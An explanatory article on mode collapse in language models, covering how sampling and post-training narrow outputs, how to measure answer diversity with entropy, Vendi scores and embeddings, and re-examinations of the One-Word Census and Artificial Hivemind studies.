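# Narrowing of language model outputs to a few familiar responses, and its effect on inference

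## What narrowing is, and how a model comes to give an answer

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. When people ask a model the same open question many times, it tends to give the same few answers. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten wordings and starting a new conversation for each request. They collected 1,008 jokes, because some replies contained more than one. Just 25 jokes accounted for over 90% of the collection. The four most frequent made up about half, and a joke about a scarecrow that wins an award for being outstanding in his field appeared 140 times.

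Newer models show the same pattern on other requests. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four current models from four developers write 20,000 stories from prompts as bare as "Write a story". About half of the stories contain a lighthouse, and about a quarter contain the name Elias. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models 96 questions that call for a one-word answer, normally eight times each. The models answered "Name a tree" with *oak* 95% of the time. They answered "Pick a word", which allows any English word, with *serendipity* 46% of the time.

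*Narrowing* means that a model's answers concentrate on a few alternatives when many would be acceptable. Researchers mostly call it mode collapse or diversity collapse. The *modal answer* to a question is the one a model, or a group of models, gives most often, such as *oak* when asked for a tree. Narrowing matters to anyone who uses model answers as evidence, for example by asking a model the same question fifty times and counting the replies, or by having it answer a survey as a member of the public. The conclusions such a count can support depend on why the answers agree.

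### From tokens to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write $p_\theta(y \mid x_{<l})$ for the probability of token $y$ at position $l$, given all the tokens before it, in a model with parameters $\theta$. A whole answer is one draw from a distribution over texts, and a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

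Because the token probabilities multiply, small differences at each step greatly change how often a response repeats. A model produces the same twenty-token joke about 1% of the time if each token has a probability of 80%, and about 82% of the time if each has a probability of 99%.

Answers can be fairly varied in wording and still be very narrow in content. Jentzsch and Kersting found 348 distinct texts among their 1,008 jokes. Stripping opening lines and formatting left 128, and they arrived at the 25 only after grouping rewordings of the same pun.

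Temperature is the setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. At temperature $T$ the software replaces each probability $p(y)$ with

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_z p(z)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution: with two candidate tokens at 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 gives 94% and 6%. Higher ones flatten it, and a temperature of 2 gives 67% and 33%. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the most probable token every time. The order of the candidates stays the same throughout.

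Raising the temperature makes narrow answers more varied, but it flattens the distribution over the whole vocabulary, so tokens that make no sense become more likely too. Suppose one token has a probability of 99% and ten thousand others share the remaining 1% equally. At temperature 2, the leading token falls to about 9%, and the other 91% is spread across the ten thousand, few of which are likely to be good continuations.

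### Base models and post-training

Developers build a chatbot in two phases. The first produces a *base model*, which is trained only to predict text, mostly from the web. It continues a prompt and has no particular tendency to answer it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It generates George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, made by training the same base model further, generates Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

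*Post-training* covers everything after the base model. It usually has several stages:

- In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers, token by token, with the same prediction objective as before.
- *Preference training* moves it towards answers that people, or other models, preferred in comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the chatbot's model then learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons directly and does without the reward model.
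- *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code.

A base model predicts best when it spreads its probability over continuations in the proportions found in its training text, so a question with many common answers should get many different answers. Preference training instead rewards the whole answers that raters like better, and their preferences may have little to do with quality. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) traces part of the narrowing to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text even when it is no better.

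### Four things that resemble narrowing

Narrowing requires both concentrated answers and a question with many acceptable answers, so it excludes questions with one right answer. A model asked fifty times for the capital of France should give the same reply each time. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made this distinction in *Artificial Hivemind*. They extracted 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed-ended queries from logs of real chatbot use, then studied repetition on a sample of the open-ended ones. Uncertain questions of fact also count as closed-ended. If the evidence favours "yes" four to one, a good assistant answers "probably" every time and does not give a flat "no" on one run in five.

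Looping is a fault within a single reply, in which the text gets stuck repeating a phrase. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), a comparison of texts from 13 models on four topics, measures the share of texts that contain such loops. Narrowing shows only when someone asks again. Either can occur without the other. A base model may be prone to loops yet begin somewhere new on each run. A chatbot may keep writing about Elias and his lighthouse without repeating a phrase within any one story.

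Some writers confuse *model collapse* with *mode collapse*. Model collapse happens when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Rare kinds of text drop out of the data first, and later models never learn them. Hamilton and Mimno cite work on model collapse in their account of mode collapse. The two are connected, since narrow output published on the web can become training data. But model collapse is a loss from one model to its successors, whereas narrowing occurs in the answers of a single model, which may well have learned the alternatives but seldom produces them.

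A model that keeps giving the same answer may still be able to give others. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye", three runs all opened with "Without a goodbye, Elara vanished", then described her side of the bed as cold. When they instead asked for a set of stories with a probability beside each, they got stories about an email from a friend who was moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables. Alternatives can also appear without special prompting. Of the 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected for *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 80.5% used a river, but others used pickpockets and glaciers.

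Models sometimes give narrow responses partly because they can't produce good alternatives. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke about cats to steer it away from its usual jokes, it said that a cat put its paw in the air because it wanted to catch a snowflake. This has the form of a joke but lacks a pun. A useful check is therefore to ask for alternatives and judge whether they are good, since a different answer alone is little evidence of ability.

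### One model repeating itself, and many models agreeing

*Within-model repetition* is one model giving similar answers each time it gets the same question. *Between-model similarity* is different models giving similar answers to the same question. Jiang and colleagues report both, calling them intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity. In one of their examples, two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a self-help page. Models from different companies can also give the same answer. The forum post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* reports that OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all responded to a request for a funny joke by saying that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. The same joke had come fourth in Jentzsch and Kersting's count, with 119 appearances.

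Either kind can occur without the other. In Parikh's data, Claude Fable 5 names *gouda* as its cheese in all eight runs, although the usual choice is *cheddar*. Two models could also each name a wide range of cheeses in the same proportions. Pooled percentages don't distinguish the two kinds. If *oak* makes up 80% of the answers from a hundred models, each model may be giving it in four runs out of five, or eighty models may always give it while the other twenty never do. The difference matters to someone planning to ask one model repeatedly.

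### Early history

Dialogue systems of the mid-2010s, built on much smaller neural networks than today's models, also gave bland and repetitive replies. They often answered quite different remarks with "I don't know".

The term *mode collapse* came from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, an image generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. These generators often fail by producing only a few kinds of picture. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer janus in November 2022, applied the term to language models. It compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which followed instructions, with the older base model davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply on every run, saying that there is no one answer and each individual must decide. Many of the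 tokens had probabilities above 99%. Davinci's continuations varied far more.

janus also altered words in the middle of a reply and had text-davinci-002 continue from there, and it usually ended with nearly the same sentence as before. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. But when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution than davinci, so it was able to spread its probability evenly in at least this setting. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little. At 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, much as the arithmetic above would suggest.

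The post's original title ended in "due to RLHF". Within two weeks janus added a correction, because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 without RLHF, using supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given top marks. janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned whether it was trained with RLHF. A follow-up post from March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, whose output was in some cases more varied than that of base models.

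This did not rule out RLHF entirely. The highly rated outputs came from earlier models, and OpenAI did not say how it had trained those, so fine-tuning may have copied a pattern that reinforcement learning had produced. janus's post also repeats a story about an OpenAI model that reinforcement learning had pushed too far towards positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's text ended up at a wedding party. The post's observations of model behaviour still hold after the correction, but its inference about the cause does not.

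### Two senses of "inference"

Engineers use *inference* to mean running a trained model to produce an answer. An "inference-time" remedy for narrowing changes the prompt or the sampling but not the training. In statistics and ordinary speech, an inference is a conclusion that a person draws from evidence. The word has this second meaning below unless otherwise noted.

Jentzsch and Kersting suspected that ChatGPT might be picking its jokes from a stored list. A random pick from 25 jokes would have produced each one about 40 times, but the real counts ranged from 140 to fewer than 20, which they took as evidence against the idea. This is evidence against a list in which every joke is equally likely, but a list with unequal weights would fit the counts just as well. Better evidence against a weighted list comes from the 99 jokes outside the top 25. About half of those were altered versions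 of the common ones, including one with a sad physics book in place of the sad math book.

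## Collecting answers and measuring how varied they are

Narrowing is a property of a set of answers, so measuring it requires collecting several answers and comparing them. The steps, in order, are to settle on the exact question, start a new conversation for each run, record the model version and settings, choose the number of runs, decide what counts as the same answer, and calculate how varied the answers are.

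### Why scoring answers one by one misses narrowing

Most tests of language models score each answer separately and average the scores. Suppose a model writes fifty different stories that each score 8 out of 10. If it instead writes one of those stories fifty times, the average is still 8. Scoring each story more accurately wouldn't reveal the repetition, which can only be seen by comparing the stories with each other.

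*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for a measurement that looks normal while the system is failing, and lists mode collapse among the causes during training. Its example of falling variety comes from Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), where accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five weekly windows while the number of output categories fell from 20 to 3. Pandey simulated the outputs and held accuracy in that range by design, though Bajaj presents the result as empirical data. The example therefore illustrates how an average can miss narrowing, but it isn't evidence that this happened in a real system.

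One solution is to score each answer for quality and the whole group for variety. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) uses a judge that rates each text, then sorts the usable ones into kinds. With eight texts, the variety score is 0 if all are of one kind and 10 if all are of different kinds. Four usable texts of different kinds and four unusable ones score 3.33. Eight usable texts split evenly between two kinds get the same score, so the quality scores are needed to tell the two cases apart.

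### Asking the question

Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In the One-Word Census, Parikh found that models asked to "Name a gemstone" said *diamond* 30% of the time and *sapphire* 27%. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone", they said *diamond* 88% of the time. Every run should therefore use exactly the same text, and a claim about a topic in general needs evidence from several wordings.

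The order in which a prompt lists options also affects the answers. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick at random from *left, right, up, down, fire*, and the models favoured *up*. When the list began with *up, down*, they favoured *left* and *right*. Anyone measuring which option a model prefers should shuffle the options between runs and record each order.

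Each run needs a fresh conversation, because earlier answers that the model can see affect its later ones. Gu and colleagues also asked for random digits from 0 to 9. In separate requests, the models strongly favoured a few digits. When the prompt listed all the earlier draws, Gemini 2.5 Pro spread its answers fairly evenly, but it tended to move away from the digit it had just given. Asking for many answers in one reply has a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed to reproduce any of the target distributions when they gave one number per request. When they gave a batch of numbers at once, the best model reproduced 40% of the distributions and the median model 7%. A batch is therefore likely to overstate the variety that separate users would see.

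The record for each run should include the exact model version, the date, the company hosting the model, any system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question), the temperature and the reasoning setting. A requested setting may not take effect. When Parikh requested temperature 0, only 58 of 105 models gave less varied answers. The other 47, including all the Claude models and all the GPT models since GPT-5, gave answers as varied as before. The host also affects the answers. Parikh ran a compressed copy of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning locally, and its most common answer matched that of the hosted version in only 58 of 96 categories.

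Parikh tested 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning first, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers under their normal settings than with reasoning turned off.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a model gives the same answer on every one of $n$ runs. If all other answers together have probability $q$, the chance of this is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

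$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model gives the same answer in all ten runs, the combined probability of all other answers could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With a hundred identical answers, the upper limit falls to about 3%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the model doesn't change between them.

Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often the most common answer occurs. If eight of ten answers are the same, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 44% to 97%. If eighty of a hundred are the same, the interval is 71% to 87%.

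Small samples also make a model look narrower than it is, because they miss its rarer answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate that under a simple model in which a few answers are common and the rest increasingly rare, ten runs should miss at least one answer once there are more than four. The number of answers that appear exactly once gives a hint of how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability is

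$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of answers that appear once. If ten runs produce *river* eight times, *weaver* once and *thief* once, the estimate is 2/10, so about 20% of the probability belongs to answers that haven't appeared yet. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The formula is no help when all the answers are identical, since it then gives zero, whereas the interval above still allows 26%.

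McCabe and colleagues used a related correction to estimate entropy, a measure of variety, from ten answers. They compared the estimates with a reference value computed from a hundred answers and the model's own probabilities. On a set of biomedical questions, the correction cut the mean squared error by more than half for each of the five models they tested. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which proposes another such correction, reports the largest gains at the smallest sample sizes.

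Researchers need many runs of a question to support a claim about that question, but to support a claim about a model's general tendency, they need many questions and can run each one fewer times. Parikh's eight runs on each of 96 questions were enough to separate the most and least conventional models, but too few to show that any one of the 5,460 pairs of models shared unusual answers more often than expected.

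### Deciding which answers are the same

One-word answers are easy to compare because a program can simply check whether they match. Parikh's program first puts them in lower case, strips punctuation, merges singulars with plurals, and merges spelling variants from a list that Parikh reviewed.

Longer answers need to be grouped by meaning. The method that McCabe and colleagues build on puts two answers in the same group if a classifier decides that each implies the other. The judge in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* uses a coarser rule. It counts two texts as different kinds if they differ in topic, purpose, genre or structure, but not if one paraphrases the other or they share a template and differ only in a name, as with two lighthouse stories whose keepers have different names.

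Which rule is better depends on the purpose. A publisher worried about repeated plots needs to group stories by plot, while a researcher studying word choice may want exact matches. It's best to choose the rule before looking at the results, because the choice can change the figures considerably.

### Measures that start from counts

Of the ten metaphors for time above, eight are *river*, one is *weaver* and one is *thief*, so the shares $p_i$ are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The simplest measure is the share of the most common answer, which is 80% here. It is easy to explain, but it doesn't reflect how the other answers are distributed, and would still be 80% if the other two were both *weaver*.

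Shannon entropy uses all the shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when every answer is the same and rises as answers become more numerous and more evenly distributed. Here it is 0.64. This is easier to interpret as an *effective number of answers*, the number of equally common answers that would be as varied as the observed set. That number is $e^H$, or about 1.9, so the model's answers are about as varied as if it used two metaphors equally often.

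The inverse Simpson index is another effective number. The probability that two answers drawn at random are the same is $\sum_i p_i^2$, and its inverse is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{1}{0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01} \approx 1.5$$

Squaring makes small shares smaller, so rare answers count for less than they do in the entropy version. Both measures belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this family to items that are partly alike. The family ranges from the plain count of different answers, here 3, to one divided by the share of the most common answer, here 1.25.

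| Measure | Formula | Eight *river*, one *weaver*, one *thief* |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the modal answer | $\max_i p_i$ | 80% |
| Different answers | $k$ | 3 |
| Shannon entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 0.64 |
| Effective number, by entropy | $e^H$ | 1.9 |
| Effective number, by inverse Simpson | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 1.5 |
| Chance that two answers differ, corrected for sample size | $1 - \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{n(n-1)}$ | 38% |

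In the last row, $n_i$ is the number of times answer $i$ appears. The uncorrected chance that two answers differ, $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, is 34%. This estimate is too low on average because it allows an answer to be paired with itself. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses the corrected version to compare correct solutions to mathematical problems. It computes a value for each problem and averages these values. Pooling all the pairs would give easy problems more weight, since they yield more correct solutions.

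The rule for grouping answers affects all of these numbers. If *weaver* and *thief* count as one answer because both compare time to a person, the entropy version falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

Some researchers divide entropy by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which depends on the maximum they use. Pandey divides by the logarithm of the number of categories present in each window. In the simulated collapse from 20 categories to 3, this score fell only from 0.97 to 0.87, because the three remaining categories were still fairly evenly represented. The effective number, calculated from the same figures, fell from about 18 to 2.6.

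A study with many questions may also report the single-cluster rate, the share of questions on which all of a model's answers fall into one group.

### Measures of wording and of meaning

When answers are too long or too different to sort into groups, researchers compare the texts directly. The oldest method counts distinct word sequences. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) divides the number of distinct sequences in a set of responses by the total number of sequences.

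This score measures only wording. "Time is a river carrying us onward" and "The hours flow past like water" express the same idea but share no words, so their single-word score is 1, the maximum. "Time is a weaver" and "Time is a thief" score only 5/8 because they share three of their four words, even though their ideas differ.

Because common words recur, the plain ratio also tends to fall as answers get longer. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, therefore use a corrected version. For $U$ different sequences among $T$ in total, and a vocabulary of size $V$, it is

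$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right]}$$

The denominator is the expected number of different items in $T$ draws from $V$ equally likely items. The ratio is averaged over sequence lengths of one to five tokens.

For meaning, researchers mostly use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and training has arranged these so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The mean embedding distance of $K$ answers with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ is

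$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way, and higher values mean that the answers differ more.

Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt from models in the Olmo 3 family. On story prompts, the score for distinct sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for a fully trained reasoning model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model therefore varied its wording more but its content less. Some of the rise in the first score may be because base models tend to loop, which lowers their count of distinct sequences.

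Embeddings mainly reflect what a text is about, so two answers that take opposite sides can have similar embeddings. Contradiction scores address this by using an inference classifier, which estimates the probability that one text implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, average the difference over both directions and all pairs of answers, and subtract that average from 1. Answers that all imply one another score near 0, unrelated answers score near 1, and answers that mostly conflict score above 1.

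On prompts about contested values, the reasoning model's embedding distance was 0.09, compared with 0.41 for the base model. Its contradiction score stayed above 1, however, which means its similar texts still made conflicting claims. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether these conflicts were different points of view or incoherence. They were also applying the classifier to long answers when it had been trained on single sentences, so they compared the answers sentence by sentence, matching sentences by position.

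The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, turns similarities into an effective number. The user first chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and fills an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every pair. The table divided by $n$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, which are non-negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

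$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If every pair of answers is either identical or completely different, the Vendi Score equals the entropy version of the effective number, which is 1.9 for the ten metaphors. If each pair of different metaphors counts as half alike, the score drops to about 1.7. On the story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found scores of 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the reasoning model, out of a possible 16.

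The mean distance is harder to interpret than the Vendi Score because it levels off as the number of different answers grows. In a large sample split evenly among wholly different answers, the mean distance is 0.5 for two answers, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight, while the Vendi Score is 2, 4 and 8.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. They advise against the mean distance, which did worse than several alternatives. They favour Graph Entropy, whose average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88, followed by the Vendi Score with 0.77. No measure responded to only one of the three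 properties.

The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean distance did reasonably well on both the number of topics and their evenness with one alternative model, but none of the measures could detect differences in meaning when the model was built to detect style. The ranking of the measures may not hold for ten or fifty answers to one prompt, which are a very different kind of set from 10,000 encyclopedia sentences. Where answers can be sorted into groups, counting the groups is easier to check, because readers can look at the groups and disagree with the sorting.

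### The One-Word Census

Parikh's census is a good design to copy because it removes most of these choices. Every run is a new conversation with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. The census has 96 questions, 31 of them from two earlier, smaller versions, and it collected 78,348 valid answers from 105 models. The program compares answers by exact match, which avoids the dispute over how close two embeddings must be before two answers count as the same.

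Each model gets a score for how surprising its answers are, given what the other models say. Suppose the other models gave $N$ answers to a question, and $c(a)$ of these were the answer $a$. With $V$ different answers in all, counting the model's own, the surprisal of $a$ is

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{c(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

A model's score is the average surprisal of all its answers. One extra bit means its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models. For the tree question, $N$ is about 830. If the models name 15 different trees, *oak* has a surprisal of about 0.1 bits, and a tree that no other model named has about 9.7. The added 1 keeps the surprisal of a new answer finite. The panel includes sixteen GPT models, so a model's relatives could make its answers look more ordinary. But the ranking hardly changed when Parikh rescored each model without its relatives.

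In 28 of the 96 categories, including trees, one answer made up at least 80% of the answers. The most common answer made up 58% in the median category, and only 23% for virtues, where it was *honesty*. "Pick a word" produced 122 different words. *Apple* came second to *serendipity*, with only 44 of the 816 answers.

Models that don't give the most common answer mostly give the same alternative. *Mustard* makes up 91% of the condiment answers other than *ketchup*, and *Tesla* makes up 95% of the inventor answers other than *Edison*. Answers were also concentrated when Parikh asked the 44 models in an earlier version for an unusual fruit, with *durian* and *rambutan* together making up 78%.

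The one-word limit could have created this agreement, so Parikh also asked the questions without it and took the first answer each reply settled on. In this comparison, *oak* made up 95% of answers without the limit and 94% with it, while *rose* made up 85% without it and 93% with it. Categories of names were the exception. For example, the most common painter was *Picasso* with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it, probably because "Picasso" works better as a single word. The ranking of models also changed, with a correlation of only 0.58 between the two conditions. The census is therefore better evidence about the models as a group than about how any one of them behaves in ordinary use.

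Another possible explanation is that models favor common words. Parikh tested this with a list of English word frequencies. The modal answer was also the most common English word among the models' answers in only 14 of 96 categories. *Potato* is a more common word than *carrot*, yet it made up only 4 of the 828 answers for vegetables, and *serendipity* ranked 113th in English frequency among the 122 words that models picked. Drawing from the same answers in proportion to their frequency in English would give the modal answer an average share of 12%, but the actual average was 63%. Word frequency does help a little to predict which answers appear at all.

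People also have favourite answers. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers of US undergraduates in a study from around 2004. The most common answer in a category made up, on average, 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For example, 31% of the students named *oak* first when asked for trees. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. The clearest exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France and Canada.

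Each student counted once, but each model gave several answers, so Parikh repeated the comparison with one vote per model in the 14 categories with full data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and one country's undergraduates are probably less varied than people in general.

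Scores for individual models ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Answers that no other model gave made up 32% of Phi-4's total. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found seven invalid, such as *barometer* for a type of weather, so a high score isn't a sign of quality. Scores can also rise for different reasons. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 because its answers varied from run to run, and at temperature 0 its score fell to 0.94, the lowest in the panel. Claude Fable 5, which steadily prefers *gouda*, scored 1.76 because some of its fixed answers are unusual.

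Newer models are not consistently more conventional than older ones. Scores fell over successive releases in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, with Gemini going from 2.11 for 2.5 Pro to 1.13 for 3.6 Flash. Claude scores also fell until Opus 4.5, but several later models scored higher, including Opus 5 at 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. Across six families, scores declined weakly with release order, with a correlation of −0.27. When Parikh compared models only within the same size class, small or large, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

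## Choosing what to compare the measurement with

Suppose fifty answers to one prompt have a mean cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. This could be a sign of narrowing, or any fifty sensible answers to the prompt might score the same because they share a language, a topic and a format. Telling which is true requires a *baseline*, a level of similarity or variety to compare the measurement with.

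The baseline also has to come from the same embedding model as the measurement, because similarity scores differ between models. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of the same human-written answers with two embedding models and got means of 0.66 and 0.73. A threshold such as 0.8 therefore doesn't carry over between models.

### Possible baselines

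The easiest baseline to obtain is the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, because researchers already have these answers. The comparison shows whether the embedding model can tell topics apart. But answers to the same prompt can easily exceed this baseline just by sharing a topic. Two reviews of the same film would score as far more similar than a film review and a cake recipe, even if the reviewers disagreed about everything.

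A stricter baseline pairs answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs share a topic and a format, so if ordinary pairs of answers are more alike than these, some of them probably repeat an idea. Someone has to decide what counts as a different idea, though. And if models wrote all the answers, any style the models share raises the baseline and hides part of the narrowing.

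The base model is the natural comparison for measuring what post-training changed, because the finished model was trained from it. However, a base model can write incoherently, and incoherent text looks varied. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, left the base model out of their comparison because its stories were incoherent and kept breaking the word limit. Davey and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 models seemed highly varied in Japanese and Basque only because their text was incoherent.

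Some prompts fix the right distribution themselves. A fair ten-sided die gives each number 10% of the time, so researchers can compare a model's rolls with an exact target and need neither embeddings nor human answers. They do have to allow for the number of runs. On average, the number of different results in ten fair rolls is only

$$10\left(1 - 0.9^{10}\right) \approx 6.5$$

so a model that gives six or seven different numbers in ten runs is no narrower than the die. Most open questions have no such target. Nobody wants a model to name every species of tree equally often.

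Much of this research comes from the worry that models will replace more varied human writing. Human answers are the right baseline for that worry, and also when models stand in for people. But they are hard to collect now that paid respondents may use chatbots, and the result depends on which people answer. Parikh's comparison, for example, used undergraduates.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

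The best-known measurement of narrowing used unrelated prompts as its baseline. Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models on 100 queries from their collection of about 26,000, all checked by people to be open-ended. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and query, the mean similarity among the answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the mean similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For the baseline, answers were paired at random from the whole pool, and their similarities all fell between 0.1 and 0.2.

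The study's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues collected 1,250 answers from 25 models and plotted the answers' vectors in two dimensions. They reported "just two primary clusters", a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

In announcing the paper's Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, the University of Washington's Allen School (2026) suggested that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique responses. Jiang and colleagues had not tested this, since they collected people's ratings of model answers but no answers written by people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might well repeat it too.

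They also took the 50 most similar answers to each query and counted how many of the 25 models had produced them. The average was about 8, which they read as strong convergence, since models with nothing in common would give 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. The average of 8 is nearer to 1 than to 22. The 22 is only a rough guide, because the most similar answers are not a random draw, and nobody has measured what 25 varied writers would score.

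### A stricter baseline

Jiang and colleagues shared the answers from 43 of their models with Schaeffer and colleagues, who published their re-examination in September 2026. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated prompts, their baseline, had a median similarity of about 0.11, and only one pair in 2,000 passed 0.8. They then looked at answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, which they identified in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers with a clustering algorithm and paired answers from different groups. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per prompt and assign each to one core idea.

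| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different ideas (by clustering) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (by labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt and same model, any ideas (original study) | not given | 81% | 61% |

Two responses can therefore score above 0.8 even when one uses a river metaphor and the other a thief metaphor. Much of the similarity in the original study comes from the responses answering the same prompt. The shared prompt doesn't explain all of it, because the study's pairs scored above 0.8 about twice as often as pairs that clustering identified as having different ideas, and about three times as often as pairs that labels identified that way.

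These ratios are rough. The 61% comes from a run with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the figure under ordinary sampling is at least as high, so the ratios would be at least as large with that method. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but it may be a share of queries, because they say this run used the same setup as another analysis, which sorted queries by average similarity. If so, the ratios compare averages with single pairs. Their pairs also come from one model at a time, while most of the different-idea pairs probably come from two models, so part of the gap could reflect each model's habits of phrasing.

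The different-idea baseline also varies greatly between prompts. Estimated by clustering, it ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another, and was above 0.8 on 11 of the 50 prompts. No single threshold can suit all of these prompts, so each one needs its own baseline.

Similarity is also only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. Given one pair of answers that shares an idea and one that doesn't, the first pair has the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

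The two groups agree on the measurement but disagree about how to interpret it. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from 15 mostly newer models and found a mean within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the original study.

### One dominant metaphor and a tail of others

A two-dimensional plot of embeddings discards most of the information in them. The two plotted dimensions captured only about 18% of the variation in the original study's metaphors about time from the 43 shared models. Groups that are separate in the full space can overlap in such a plot.

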